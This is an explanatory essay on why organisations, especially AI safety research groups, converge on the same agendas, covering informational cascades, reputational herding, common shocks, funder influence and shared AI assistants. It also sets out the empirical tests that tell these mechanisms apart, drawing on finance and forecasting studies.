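Ben copies Anna here because employers notice whether he was right but ignore how much was at stake. A 55 per cent chance of being right is therefore good enough for him, though it would be too low if he bore the losses. He is not copying her out of fear of failing alone, since blame-sharing plays no part when errors are independent.

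The same gap can work in the other direction. If Anna had received a bad signal and declined, and Ben had received a good one, he would again have been at 55 per cent. A manager paid by results would decline whichever signal he had, so later managers would learn nothing from his decision. Ben would instead invest to show that his signal was good. The owner of the money would lose 0.125 on average, but everyone deciding after Ben would know his signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that career concerns can sometimes improve the pooling of information in this way.

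### When people gain by standing apart

The models described so far assume that people don't know their own ability. People who do know it may have an incentive to deviate from others more than their evidence warrants, in order to look able. Economists call this anti-herding.

In Trueman's model of company earnings forecasts (*Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, 1994), analysts tend to keep their forecasts closer to existing expectations, and to other analysts' earlier forecasts, than their information justifies. But Ottaviani and Sørensen also credit Trueman with showing that people with private knowledge of their own ability want to set themselves apart.

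In a variant of the last example, Ben knows whether he is smart. Anna has invested, so Ben puts the chance of success at 69 per cent before he looks at his signal. If he is smart and the signal is bad, he lowers this to 36 per cent. He declines to invest and is happy for others to see it, because he trusts his signal and expects the outcome to prove him right.

A dumb Ben knows that his signal is worthless. He should copy Anna, since an investment with a 69 per cent chance of success has an expected return of about 0.24. But if every dumb manager copied, only smart managers would decline, so a dumb manager could pass as smart by declining. In equilibrium, a dumb Ben declines about 36 per cent of the time and gives up the expected return of 0.24 each time.

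Most people have some idea of their own ability. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, found that managers herd when they have no private information about their ability and inefficiently go against the herd when they have enough. Ottaviani and Sørensen calculated how much is enough. Suppose that half of all managers are smart and that some have received private encouragement about their ability. If smart managers always see the same signal, the encouraged ones will still copy others unless they have at least a 67 per cent chance of being smart. If smart managers err independently, 55 per cent is enough. Shared errors therefore lead many moderately confident people to copy others when they would otherwise disagree.

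Once confident managers start to contradict their predecessors, some less confident managers imitate them and dissent when they ought to follow. As a result, some of the dissent in such a group rests on good evidence and some is bluff. Because people learn about their ability as they gain experience, the theory also suggests that newcomers will copy more than veterans. Economists have tested this prediction with field data on careers.

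Evidence on mutual funds fits the idea that able people copy less. Tan (2019), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, summarises a study in which the funds most inclined to herd underperformed the least inclined by 2.28 per cent a year. But managers with poor information also have good reason to learn from others, so the gap does not show that concern for reputation caused the copying.

### Researchers, funders and slow results

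In a research community, the manager corresponds to a researcher or laboratory head, and the labour market to the funders, employers and peers who judge them. Investing in a project corresponds to taking up a research agenda, and the outcome is whether the agenda works.

Several features of the model apply well to research communities. Neither funders nor young researchers know for certain who is good at choosing problems. Able researchers also tend to make the same mistakes, because they read the same papers and experiment on similar systems, and the model requires this for blame to be shared. If a popular agenda fails, a funder can reasonably think that most good researchers believed in it. A laboratory that stayed out of a successful agenda can't point to many good researchers who made the same mistake.

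Research results can take years, and funders have to decide on renewals before then. In *How will they fare on “Judgment Day”?*, a student paper, Oprea (2016) compares a doctor who recommends an unusual treatment with a central banker who recommends an unusual policy. Tests soon prove the doctor right. The banker's colleagues may wait years for the evidence, and until then they know only that the banker disagreed with them. Oprea predicts that the longer the outcome takes, the more agreement matters and the less accuracy matters.

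Ben's figures support this. Suppose an agenda has a 45 per cent chance of success, and a laboratory known to follow its own evidence has taken it up. A second laboratory has a bad signal about the agenda, and the two laboratories' errors are independent. If the funder will judge the second laboratory after the outcome is known, that laboratory expects a reputation of 0.467 if it stays out and 0.434 if it joins, so it stays out. If the funder has to judge it beforehand, it still expects 0.467 if it stays out but 0.529 if it joins, so it joins despite its bad signal.

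Career concerns also make graded choice a weaker safeguard against cascades. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) studies experts who want to appear well informed and can send any message they like. In the model, observers can believe at most two different messages, so the experts convey which way their evidence points but not how strongly. Observers are also slow to learn who is a good expert. If a laboratory's reputation is at stake, its funder can't take a claim to be 55 per cent convinced at face value, even though the claim may be true.

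Researchers may also tell a funder what it already believes, even with no predecessor to copy. In the model with independent errors, Anna reports her signal honestly only if employers are initially between 35 and 65 per cent sure that the project will succeed. Outside that range, she makes the choice they favour whatever she has seen. Brandenburger and Polak reached a similar result in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* for managers who care about their firm's current share price. These managers make the choice the stock market already favours, and waste more information than profit-maximising firms that herd.

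Concern for reputation can also make many people abandon their projects at once after a small common shock. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models people who keep weak projects going because giving up would hurt their reputation. A public shock then forces a small fraction of projects to close, regardless of the ability of the people running them. Many people whose projects were unaffected abandon them at the same time, because observers can no longer tell who gave up and who was unlucky. People who expect such a shock hold on to bad projects even longer. In research, a published negative result might similarly let groups that already doubted their agenda drop it without embarrassment.

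### Where the comparison strains

Unlike Ben, a researcher can often show their signal to others. A laboratory that publishes a careful failed experiment gives funders something to judge it by besides its disagreement with others, and the experiment may improve its reputation even if the agenda later succeeds. The model therefore applies best to judgements that are hard to document, such as whether a broad agenda is promising or how soon a danger will arise. It also fits work that a company does not let its staff publish.

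The managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model care only about reputation, but many researchers also care a great deal about being useful, particularly in a field that people enter to prevent harm. A fairly modest concern for results could be enough to stop them from copying. In the worked example, copying raises Ben's reputation by at most 0.07 and lowers the expected return by 0.125. He would decline to copy if he valued one unit of return as much as going from being thought certainly dumb to being thought certainly smart. Heads of organisations who have staff to pay may give reputation more weight relative to return than this.

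Credit also works differently in research. Ben does best when he and Anna are both right, at 0.65, compared with 0.53 when only he is right. But a scientist who confirms another's finding usually gets less credit than the discoverer. This should make researchers more willing than fund managers to go their own way, at least if their funders can tell a new idea from a bad one.

The model also assumes that employers eventually learn whether the project was good, even if nobody invested in it. That is plausible for shares, because anyone can look up the price later. But if every laboratory abandons a research agenda, a researcher who argued for keeping it can't be proved right, and in the model the prospect of being proved right is what makes dissent worthwhile. A researcher who refuses to join a popular agenda has a better chance of being proved right, because others will produce the result.

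Funders may judge how well a laboratory carries out its work more than which work it chose, and this can also distort its choices. Dasgupta and Sarafidis (2005) modelled administrators who are equally well informed about a problem and differ only in how well they can implement solutions. They know their own ability, which in anti-herding theory would encourage them to stand apart. Yet in every equilibrium in which they do not randomise, they ignore all their private information, and they may choose tasks that do not suit the problem.

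The employers in these models mark Ben down for disagreeing only because disagreement is evidence about his ability, and they would mark him up again if the outcome proved him right. A funder or employer who punishes dissent for its own sake gives people a different reason to conform. That reason would remain even if everybody's ability were already known.

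## Other reasons organisations turn at the same time

In informational cascades and reputational herding, organisations react to others' choices. But they can also turn together because the same news, funder or AI system influenced all of them. They may join a majority because belonging to it benefits them, or because leaving it is dangerous.

### Common shocks

Bikhchandani and Sharma call it "spurious herding" when people who face similar decisions with similar information act alike. Their example is a sudden rise in interest rates, which makes shares less attractive. Many investors sell, but each would have sold without knowing about the others. In intentional herding, people would have chosen differently if they had not seen what others did.

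A single piece of news can make organisations with different views change course at the same time. Suppose six laboratories use a method, and their estimates of the chance that it is worthwhile range from 52 to 67 per cent. Somebody then publishes a negative result from a test that is 70 per cent reliable. The least confident laboratory's estimate drops to 32 per cent and the most confident one's to 47, so all six abandon the method, even if none of them knows that the others used it. A seventh laboratory that started at 75 per cent would drop to 56 and carry on.

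When a common shock leads laboratories to change direction, those that hold out should be the ones with the strongest evidence of their own. Laboratories that cannot see one another's choices should be as likely to change direction as those that can.

They need not all move in the same direction. In another example from Bikhchandani and Sharma, domestic investors can only invest at home, while foreign investors can invest in both countries. When prospects abroad worsen, the foreign investors buy shares from the domestic ones. It looks as if one herd is buying and another is selling, although nobody has copied anyone. In AI safety, a powerful new model might similarly lead a company team to study its inner workings, while outsiders, who can only send it questions, test its behaviour.

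News of AI progress is a plausible candidate for a common shock. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, the head of the funder's grantmaking in those areas reported earlier forecasts of when AI will match or exceed human experts. The reasons included rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software and the revenue growth of AI companies, all of which the rest of the field could see too. Such news is a reason to hurry but leaves open what to work on, so it better explains why many groups might drop slow projects at once than why they would all choose the same replacement.

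To detect intentional herding, Bikhchandani and Sharma recommend allowing for public news and then checking whether people still move together more than the news would explain. They doubt that trading records can reveal much more, because the data rarely include the motive for a trade.

### One dominant funder

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety philanthropy is large but falling. It gave about 72 per cent of the listed total in 2025 and should give about 54 per cent in 2026, based on adding up the figures Manifund had collected by November 2026. Its giving is growing fast, but other donors' combined giving is growing faster, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million in its first year. Manifund's figures leave out what companies and governments spend on their own research, so Coefficient Giving's share of all AI safety spending is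 smaller.

Some of the funders also share sources of money. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. BlueDot Impact, which gives small grants to newcomers, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. When a funder's budget changes this quickly, its priorities can affect many groups in the same year.

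Organisations can also turn at the same time because they respond to the same call for proposals. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its staff concluded in early 2025 that more capable AI had made experimental safety research easier, and that the field now lacked money and people more than useful approaches. They published a detailed call listing several priority research directions. Their giving to technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. A laboratory can respond to such a call without changing its mind. It may have five projects it would like to do, and start with the one it can get money for.

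A funder can also change a field by enlarging the groups that already work on what it favours, without any group changing direction. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years so that Redwood Research could expand. After a few such grants, someone counting staff or papers might mistake the growth for a synchronized pivot.

A small change in a funder's priorities can abruptly leave a grantee short of money. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, left a handful of areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, including farmed invertebrates and wild animals, according to *An update from Good Ventures*. Funding in those two areas had supported much of the work of Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, over the previous 18 months, according to one of its supporters, who was replying to the forum question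 *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures…* Another foundation stepped in to support the insect work through 2026, but the remaining projects had no secure funding.

Some organisations change direction before a funder asks them to. In *On deference to funders* (2025), Abraham Rowe, who has worked at charities inside and outside the effective altruism movement, describes one that made a major strategic pivot based on about three sentences of written feedback, without first discussing the change with the funder. Leaders of two organisations told him they had moved towards a funder's position without fully understanding the argument for it, which is deference in the strict sense. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises donors, recalls strategy meetings in which people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?"

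Rowe had little confidence in his piece, which he posted as an unfinished draft, and neither he nor Lewars was writing mainly about AI safety. Their anecdotes show that this happens, but not how often.

Commenters on Rowe's post disagreed about the cause. One thought that funders' power explained more than respect for their judgement did, since an organisation that depends on a single funder has good reason to do what the funder likes even when it disagrees. Another replied that acting differently for money is not the same as believing differently, but tends to lead to it, because people like to think well of what they are paid to do. If they then also defer to the funder's opinion, they count that opinion twice.

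A field that follows one funder tends to share that funder's mistakes and delays. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that more capable AI made technical safety work more valuable. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already making grants in that area.

The funder is aware of the danger. Its CEO's letter warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", and the 2025 article reports that many of the funder's top grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source. Lewars would go further and have several funders of similar size. He acknowledges that new foundations might hire people with the same opinions, and that with many independent funders, a harmful project needs support from only the most optimistic one. He also says he has a financial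 interest in the question.

If a funder caused a pivot, its grantees should have changed direction soon after it issued a call for proposals or withdrew funding, and groups with other income should have changed later or not at all. Google funds the Google DeepMind interpretability team, so a philanthropic funder could have influenced that team's change of direction only indirectly.

### When joining pays more as others join

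Economists call it a payoff complementarity when an option becomes more valuable to each person as more people choose it. Bikhchandani and Sharma leave payoff complementarities out of their survey because they consider them a minor cause of herding in financial markets, though they mention bank runs as an exception. A depositor who believes the bank is sound should still withdraw if everyone else is about to, because the bank may run out of cash.

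Research groups also gain smaller benefits from working on the same approach as others. They can share code and benchmarks, hire people who already know the approach, and find reviewers who understand the work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe about the academics who took up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." These reasons don't depend on whether the approach works.

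Suppose ten laboratories work on an established agenda, which is worth 10 points to each of them on its merits, plus 1 point for each other laboratory working on it. Each gets 19. A new agenda then appears that is worth 14 on its merits, plus the same 1 point for each other laboratory. They would each get 23 if they all moved together, but a laboratory that moved alone would get only 14, so they all stay. Once three have moved, however, a fourth would get 17 by joining them and 16 by staying, so it moves too, and the rest soon follow.

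The field could therefore stay with one agenda for years and then switch to the other within months, although nobody had learned anything new about either. Anything that made a few laboratories expect the others to move would be enough, such as a conference, a call for proposals or a prominent team's public invitation to join it.

The new arrangement is also hard to undo, unlike a cascade. If later evidence cut the merits of the new agenda from 14 points to 2, each laboratory would still get 11 points by staying and only 10 by going back alone. People who stay because they benefit from working on the same agenda as others can admit that it is weak, whereas people in a cascade think it is probably the best choice.

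Working on the same topic as many others has disadvantages in research as well. Groups compete for the same discoveries, and some funders look for work that others neglect. This makes a complete turn less likely than the example suggests, particularly for groups that can build their own tools and train their own staff.

### Fear of punishment

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting in public what one privately wants or believes because of social pressure. Unlike in reputational herding, the punishment is for the opinion itself, so someone whom events later prove right could still lose a job or a grant. (Researchers may also conform simply because they enjoy agreeing with their colleagues, which requires no threat at all.)

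Kuran used this idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 took almost everyone by surprise. People differ in how many others must speak out before they dare to. Suppose ten researchers all privately doubt their field's main agenda. One will say so regardless. Two will speak once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. Only the first researcher speaks, so the field looks nearly unanimous. But if one of the two who need two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, that person speaks, and the rest follow one by one until all ten have spoken. The field seems to have changed its mind suddenly, although all ten doubted the agenda from the start.

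Funders sometimes withdraw support because of what people say. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over the recipient's public statements, which it called "contrary to the values of SFF". The fund did not cite the quality of the recipient's research.

Employers can suppress disagreement without threatening anyone. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications before publication. The employee thought this affected which projects people were willing to take on, because nobody wants to spend months on work that the company may not let them publish. This is one person's anonymous account, and it describes people avoiding a subject more than misstating their views about it. Still, this kind of review could make companies' published research more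 alike than their researchers' opinions are, even if staff were not afraid to criticise AI companies openly.

Anonymous surveys would help reveal preference falsification, because people should express doubts in them that they leave out of signed statements. Anonymity should make no difference in an informational cascade, where people sincerely consider the majority's choice the best bet. People who herd for the sake of their reputation also hide doubts, but would gladly mention them once the results had proved them right. Someone who fears punishment for the opinion itself may keep quiet even then.

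### AI assistants as a shared signal

Researchers who ask the same AI system which papers to read or which experiments to run may all get similar answers. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models a related case, in which people judge one after another whether an online claim is true. Each person has a private impression and sees the AI's prediction and the earlier judgements. If the AI is at least as reliable as one person's impression, everyone from the first person onward agrees with it, whether it is right or wrong, and nobody's private impression influences the crowd. The AI's prediction works like the early public announcement described above, which made late laboratories less accurate.

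Some evidence suggests that AI systems narrow the range of ideas. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 research areas. They combined five language models with five ways of organising the work, from a single request to teams of agents that criticised one another's proposals. Each run started from five published papers, and all the instructions asked for novelty.

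To measure breadth, Tang and Yang converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the average distance between ideas in the same area. The AI-generated ideas were closer together than human papers in the same areas, with an average distance of 0.554 compared with 0.599. They were also closer to the five starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322 compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited those papers. The AI-generated ideas covered 28.5 per cent of the keywords that were most common in their field the following year, while the later human papers covered 36.5 per cent.

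Using a variety of models closed only about a third of the gap with human papers, with an average distance of 0.570 between ideas from different models. Four of the five models were fairly small, but that does not seem to explain the result, because OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 produced the narrowest range of ideas. But in practice researchers choose among an assistant's suggestions and add their own, so a field that uses these tools should narrow less than the tools' output does.

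A 7.5 per cent reduction in breadth is modest, but the effect could be greater if AI systems also see what others have chosen. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, adapted the music-download experiment described earlier. He gave 1,000 separate copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and asked each copy which articles it would read in full. The copies chose one after another in ten communities of 100. In half the communities, each copy could see how many earlier copies had picked each article.

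| | No information about others | Earlier choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| Articles chosen per copy | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Articles that at least one copy chose | 90 | 73 |
| Articles that received 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |

All 1,000 copies chose the same article, and the overall rankings in the two halves were almost identical. Seeing earlier choices therefore mostly strengthened preferences that the copies already shared. But the correlation between the copies' choices and human readers' downloads was only about 0.04, so a field that relied on such a system to select its reading could converge on papers it would otherwise have ignored.

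In another experiment with 200 copies, Chupilkin added five fake choices to the counts of randomly selected articles. Later copies chose these articles 60 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the same articles without the head start. The copies had been told that the counts showed earlier choices, so it was not unreasonable for them to take notice, but an arbitrary head start largely decided which of these articles they chose. All the copies came from one model, and reading took them no effort, so human researchers who used such a system would probably be harder to sway.

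Agreement among organisations is weaker evidence that they are right if they all consulted the same assistant. Suppose five laboratories that cannot see one another's choices all adopt a method that initially had a 50 per cent chance of being worthwhile. If each ran its own independent test that is right 70 per cent of the time, the probability that the method is worthwhile rises to 98.6 per cent. If they all relied on the same answer from one equally reliable assistant, the probability is only 70 per cent.

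An onlooker who at first thinks it equally likely that the five laboratories shared an assistant or tested the method separately should put the probability that it works at 74 per cent. Five separate tests seldom all agree, so their agreement raises the probability of a shared assistant from 50 to 85 per cent. If the assistant were right only 60 per cent of the time, the probability that the method works would be 66 per cent, and a sixth laboratory whose own test had failed would reject it. Suspecting a common source can therefore make a cascade less likely, because people go back to using their own evidence.

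Many people would probably not make this adjustment, just as March and Ziegelmeyer's participants counted copied guesses as separate evidence. Laboratories also rarely know when an assistant has influenced another laboratory's decision.

If shared AI assistants are causing research groups to converge, groups that have never been in contact should make similar choices, especially in tasks they hand over to AI, such as searching the literature. Their choices should also shift together when a company releases a new model. These patterns should be weak or absent in convergence that happened before researchers began to rely on AI.

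## Tests that tell the mechanisms apart

Members of a group often behave alike, and it is hard to tell why from their behaviour alone. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called this the reflection problem and compared the group's average behaviour to a blurred mirror image of its members. A researcher who tests for group influence by comparing each member with that average will tend to find a match whether or not the members paid attention to one another, because the average consists of their own behaviour.

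Suppose that laboratories move staff to a new agenda for two reasons, a piece of news and one another's example. A laboratory that has heard the news moves c per cent of its staff on that account, and every laboratory also moves b times the average share that the group moves. If all of them have heard the news, the average A must satisfy

A = c + bA, so A = c / (1 − b).

Each laboratory moves 20 per cent of its staff if the news alone moves 20 per cent and the laboratories ignore one another (b = 0). Each also moves 20 per cent if the news alone moves only 10 per cent and each laboratory copies half of the average move (b = 0.5). Perfect staffing records would therefore be the same in both cases.

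Copying is easier to detect if only half of the laboratories hear the news. Laboratories that ignore one another then move 20 per cent of their staff if they heard the news and none if they did not. Laboratories that copy one another move 15 per cent if they heard it and 5 per cent if they did not. The average is 10 per cent in both cases, so the researcher should look at the laboratories that never heard the news.

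Even this test works only if the researcher knows how far those laboratories would have moved anyway, perhaps from a similar group that heard nothing. If the first group also shares a funder that favours the agenda, the funder could account for the same 5 per cent. The researcher must also know in advance which laboratories watch which others, and Manski proved that nobody can work this out from behaviour alone. Cohen-Cole (2004) argued that the problem can be solved when people respond to several groups, as a university laboratory might if it watches both other universities and a company team.

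Economists have tended to explain similar behaviour by individual circumstances, and sociologists by social influence. Manski thought both views survived because researchers could not readily decide between them with the available data. He listed two other sources of evidence: experiments that randomly assign people to groups, and people's own statements about why they act as they do.

### What each mechanism predicts

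Cascades and reputational herding both involve imitation, so evidence that people imitate one another does not show why they do it. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that the two models can predict the same sequence of choices. A test therefore needs data beyond the choices themselves, such as careers, confidential opinions or the evidence people held when they chose.

The predictions in the table differ because people in a cascade respond to the evidence they infer from others' choices, people who herd for reputation respond to whoever is judging them, and people who experience a common shock respond to the news itself.

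| What to look at | Informational cascade | Reputational herding | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who deviates | People with unusually strong evidence, at any career stage | People with secure reputations or confidence in their own ability, usually later in a career | People whose own evidence or circumstances outweigh the news, at any career stage |
| Anonymous views | Same choice as in public | Less favourable to the majority's choice than public views | Same choice as in public |
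| Publishing evidence and reasons with choices | Mistaken choices get corrected | Little changes while people can pick what to publish | Little changes, and organisations cite the same news |
| Modest contrary news | Can reverse everybody quickly | Reverses few people if blame is shared | Reverses only those who were nearly undecided |
| Early and late movers | Early movers followed their own evidence, and late ones did not | As in a cascade, with insecure people waiting longest | Both followed the news, and the late ones heard it later or needed longer to act |
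| Cost of failure | The same alone or in company | Lower in company, if able people tend to make the same mistakes | The same alone or in company |

Some of these predictions depend on details of the models. If able people make mistakes independently of one another, a reputational herd is about as fragile as a cascade, and failing alongside others hurts a person's reputation no less than failing alone. Anonymous answers also cannot distinguish reputational herding from fear of punishment.

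An anonymous survey should also ask separately what people's own evidence suggests and what they now think is best. Many people in a cascade would answer that their own evidence points against the majority's choice but that they still favour it. If the survey asked only about their own evidence, they would look like people hiding an unpopular opinion.

### Fund managers who stand out

Most of the tests come from finance, because many people there do similar jobs and their choices and results are recorded. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 managers who each had sole charge of a US share fund between 1992 and 1994. The data had 1,320 observations, each covering one fund for one year. They counted a manager as terminated if the manager lost the fund and then either disappeared from the industry's records or ended up with less money to manage.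 This happened in 15.5 per cent of cases.

A 44-year-old manager, the average age, whose risk-adjusted return was ten percentage points below average was about 7 percentage points more likely to be terminated. For a 34-year-old manager, the increase was 14 points. Employers appear to learn more from one bad year when they have seen less of a manager's record, as career concerns would predict. But Chevalier and Ellison noted that older managers may instead have become entrenched.

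They then tested whether managers who fail alone are more likely to be terminated than managers who fail along with others. They measured how far each manager's mix of industries differed from that of similar funds and compared managers with the same returns. Among 35-year-olds who trailed the market, those whose mix was one standard deviation more unusual were 4.5 percentage points more likely to be terminated. Among 45-year-olds, the difference was 2.7 points.

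Young managers gained nothing by beating the market with an unusual mix, either. A 35-year-old who did so was about 2 percentage points more likely to be terminated than one who beat it with a conventional mix, though this difference could be due to chance. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, too, a manager does better to be right with a colleague than alone.

Young managers behaved as if they knew that employers punished unusual choices. Those ten years younger than average held a mix of industries about 11 per cent closer to the typical fund's, and their market exposure and other risk were similarly close to the norm. This is weak evidence for reputational herding on its own, because younger managers may also know less and so have good reason to follow others. The dismissals are stronger evidence, because a cascade would not explain why employers dismissed managers for unusual choices after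 allowing for returns.

Chevalier and Ellison could not assign unusual portfolios to managers at random, and employers might have had reasons unconnected with ability for punishing the managers who held them. For example, customers who buy a growth fund expect it to hold growth shares. Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, left in 1996 after the press criticised him for concentrating on technology shares and then moving into cash and bonds, although his overall record was outstanding. The New York Times thought the trouble was "not his underperformance, but how he did it". An employer who thinks this way would punish a deviation even if it revealed nothing about the manager's ability.

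A later large-sample study, *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking*, also found that managers at greater risk of losing their jobs strayed less from their peers. Managers who had done much better than their peers were less likely to be fired and took more risk relative to them.

### Stock analysts

Stock analysts publish forecasts of company earnings, so anyone can compare them with the average forecast (the consensus) and later with actual earnings. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, those far from the consensus.

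Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often. We would expect people with insecure reputations to wait for others, but less informed people also have the most to gain from waiting. As with the fund managers, differences in information explain the analysts' behaviour more easily than they explain the penalty for boldness.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, a better record or a larger employer, and less likely if they followed many industries. Bold forecasts were also more accurate than herding forecasts. These results fit the career-concerns explanation, but each of these characteristics could also reflect the quality of an analyst's information. An analyst who covers six industries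 probably knows less about each than one who covers two, and so has good reason to give more weight to other analysts' forecasts.

In John Graham's 1999 study of investment newsletters, writers were more likely to follow the recommendations of Value Line, a well-known advisory service, if their ability was low or their reputation was high. A good reputation can make people cautious rather than bold because they have more to lose. Insecure newcomers and celebrated veterans may therefore both conform for the sake of their reputations, so career stage is at best a rough measure of who has most at stake.

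Employers also reward things other than ability. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious firms. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were also more likely to do so. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, when analysts covered shares that their own employer was helping to sell. Analysts may therefore all lean towards optimism because their employers reward it, without imitating one another.

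### Economic forecasters

In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont studied economists' predictions published in *Business Week*. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, the study covered two decades of year-end forecasts of unemployment, national output and other figures. As forecasters became older and more established, their predictions became more extreme and less accurate.

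Better information probably doesn't explain the departures from the consensus, because people who depart from it on good evidence should be right more often, and these forecasts became less accurate. Lamont concluded that concern for reputation affected the forecasts. He had worked for a forecasting firm, and he told the magazine that forecasters are paid for helping their firm's image or attracting clients.

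Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test on the Philadelphia Fed's survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. He thought a difference in method between the two surveys could explain both results. One difference is that *Business Week* names its forecasters, while the Philadelphia survey keeps them anonymous.

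If the same forecasters became more extreme with age only when their names appeared, that would be good evidence they were performing for an audience. But comparing two surveys can't establish this, because different people may have answered them. Even an anonymous forecaster may also submit the number their firm has already published.

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combined two motives in one model. Forecasters who want to seem well informed move towards the consensus, while those who want to win a contest for the best prediction move away from it, because a winning forecast brings more attention if few others made it.

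They estimated the balance between the motives from 1,318 *Business Week* forecasts of yearly output growth between 1972 and 2004. Forecasters should have given their poor private information a weight of only 13 per cent and common knowledge the other 87 per cent, but they gave their private information about 27 per cent. If common knowledge pointed to growth of 3 per cent and a forecaster's own evidence to 7 per cent, the forecaster should have predicted about 3.5 per cent but would have predicted about 4.1 per cent.

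The contest motive accounted for almost everything, and the estimated effect of concern for reputation was too small to distinguish from zero. Marinovic and colleagues warned that overconfident forecasters would produce the same pattern, and that forecasters with different initial beliefs might too. They also treated each year as independent of the last, which is unrealistic for economic growth.

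### Tests for too much boldness

Researchers can test for herding and anti-herding without knowing analysts' private information. Suppose an analyst forecasts earnings above the consensus. If the forecast is honest, actual earnings should exceed it about half the time. If the analyst is herding, the forecast is too close to the consensus, so actual earnings will exceed it more than half the time. If the analyst is anti-herding, or exaggerating, the forecast is too far from the consensus, so actual earnings will fall below it more than half the time.

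Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati used this idea in 2006 and, according to Marinovic and colleagues, found anti-herding among analysts. Averaging the results for forecasts above and below the consensus helps to remove the effect of common shocks. Suppose every analyst forecasts honestly, but an unexpected boom pushes actual earnings above 70 per cent of forecasts. Forecasts above the consensus then overshoot only 30 per cent of the time, which looks like herding, while those below it undershoot 70 per cent of the time, which looks like exaggeration. The two rates average 50 per cent, the figure for honest forecasts.

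Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, reached the same conclusion by other methods. On average, analysts put too much weight on their private information, especially when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus. This fits the rewards for optimism that Hong and Kubik found.

Not all the evidence on analysts points that way. Marinovic and colleagues also describe Jegadeesh and Kim's work on buy and sell recommendations. Share prices reacted more strongly to recommendations further from the consensus, as if investors believed that analysts are usually reluctant to depart from it and must have strong evidence when they do.

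Forecasters with poor private information should all make forecasts close to what public information suggests, even if they have never seen one another's work. So similar forecasts alone are not enough to conclude that forecasters are copying one another.

The average of honest forecasts also stays closer to common knowledge than the combined evidence warrants. If ten of the *Business Week* forecasters had independent evidence averaging 7 per cent, and common knowledge pointed to 3 per cent, each should move only 13 per cent of the way towards their own evidence, so the average forecast would be 3.5 per cent. But the ten pieces of evidence together deserve a weight of about 60 per cent, so someone who saw them all should predict about 5.4 per cent. Similarly, the average answer in a survey of a research field could stay close to the conventional view even if the researchers' combined evidence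 pointed well away from it.

### Cautious newcomers and bold veterans

The finding that young people herd is compatible with the finding that analysts exaggerate on average, because the two come from different comparisons. Hong and colleagues compared inexperienced analysts with experienced ones, while Chen and Jiang compared analysts with what their evidence justified. If private evidence deserves a weight of 13 per cent, and newcomers give it 20 per cent and veterans 30, then both groups exaggerate. But the newcomers stay closer to the consensus, so a researcher who compared only the two groups might conclude that newcomers herd.

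The age difference has several plausible causes. One bad year does less damage to a long record, so veterans can take more risk. They have also had time to learn how good they are, as in Avery and Chevalier's theory. Some may have become overconfident. Selection may also contribute, if the forecasters who stay in the field are those whose early bold predictions happened to come true.

Prendergast and Stole predicted the opposite pattern. In their model, young managers know how good their information is and act boldly to prove it. Older managers avoid changing course because a change would suggest they had been wrong. Chevalier and Ellison doubted that the model fitted fund managers, who probably learn their ability at about the same time as their employers do.

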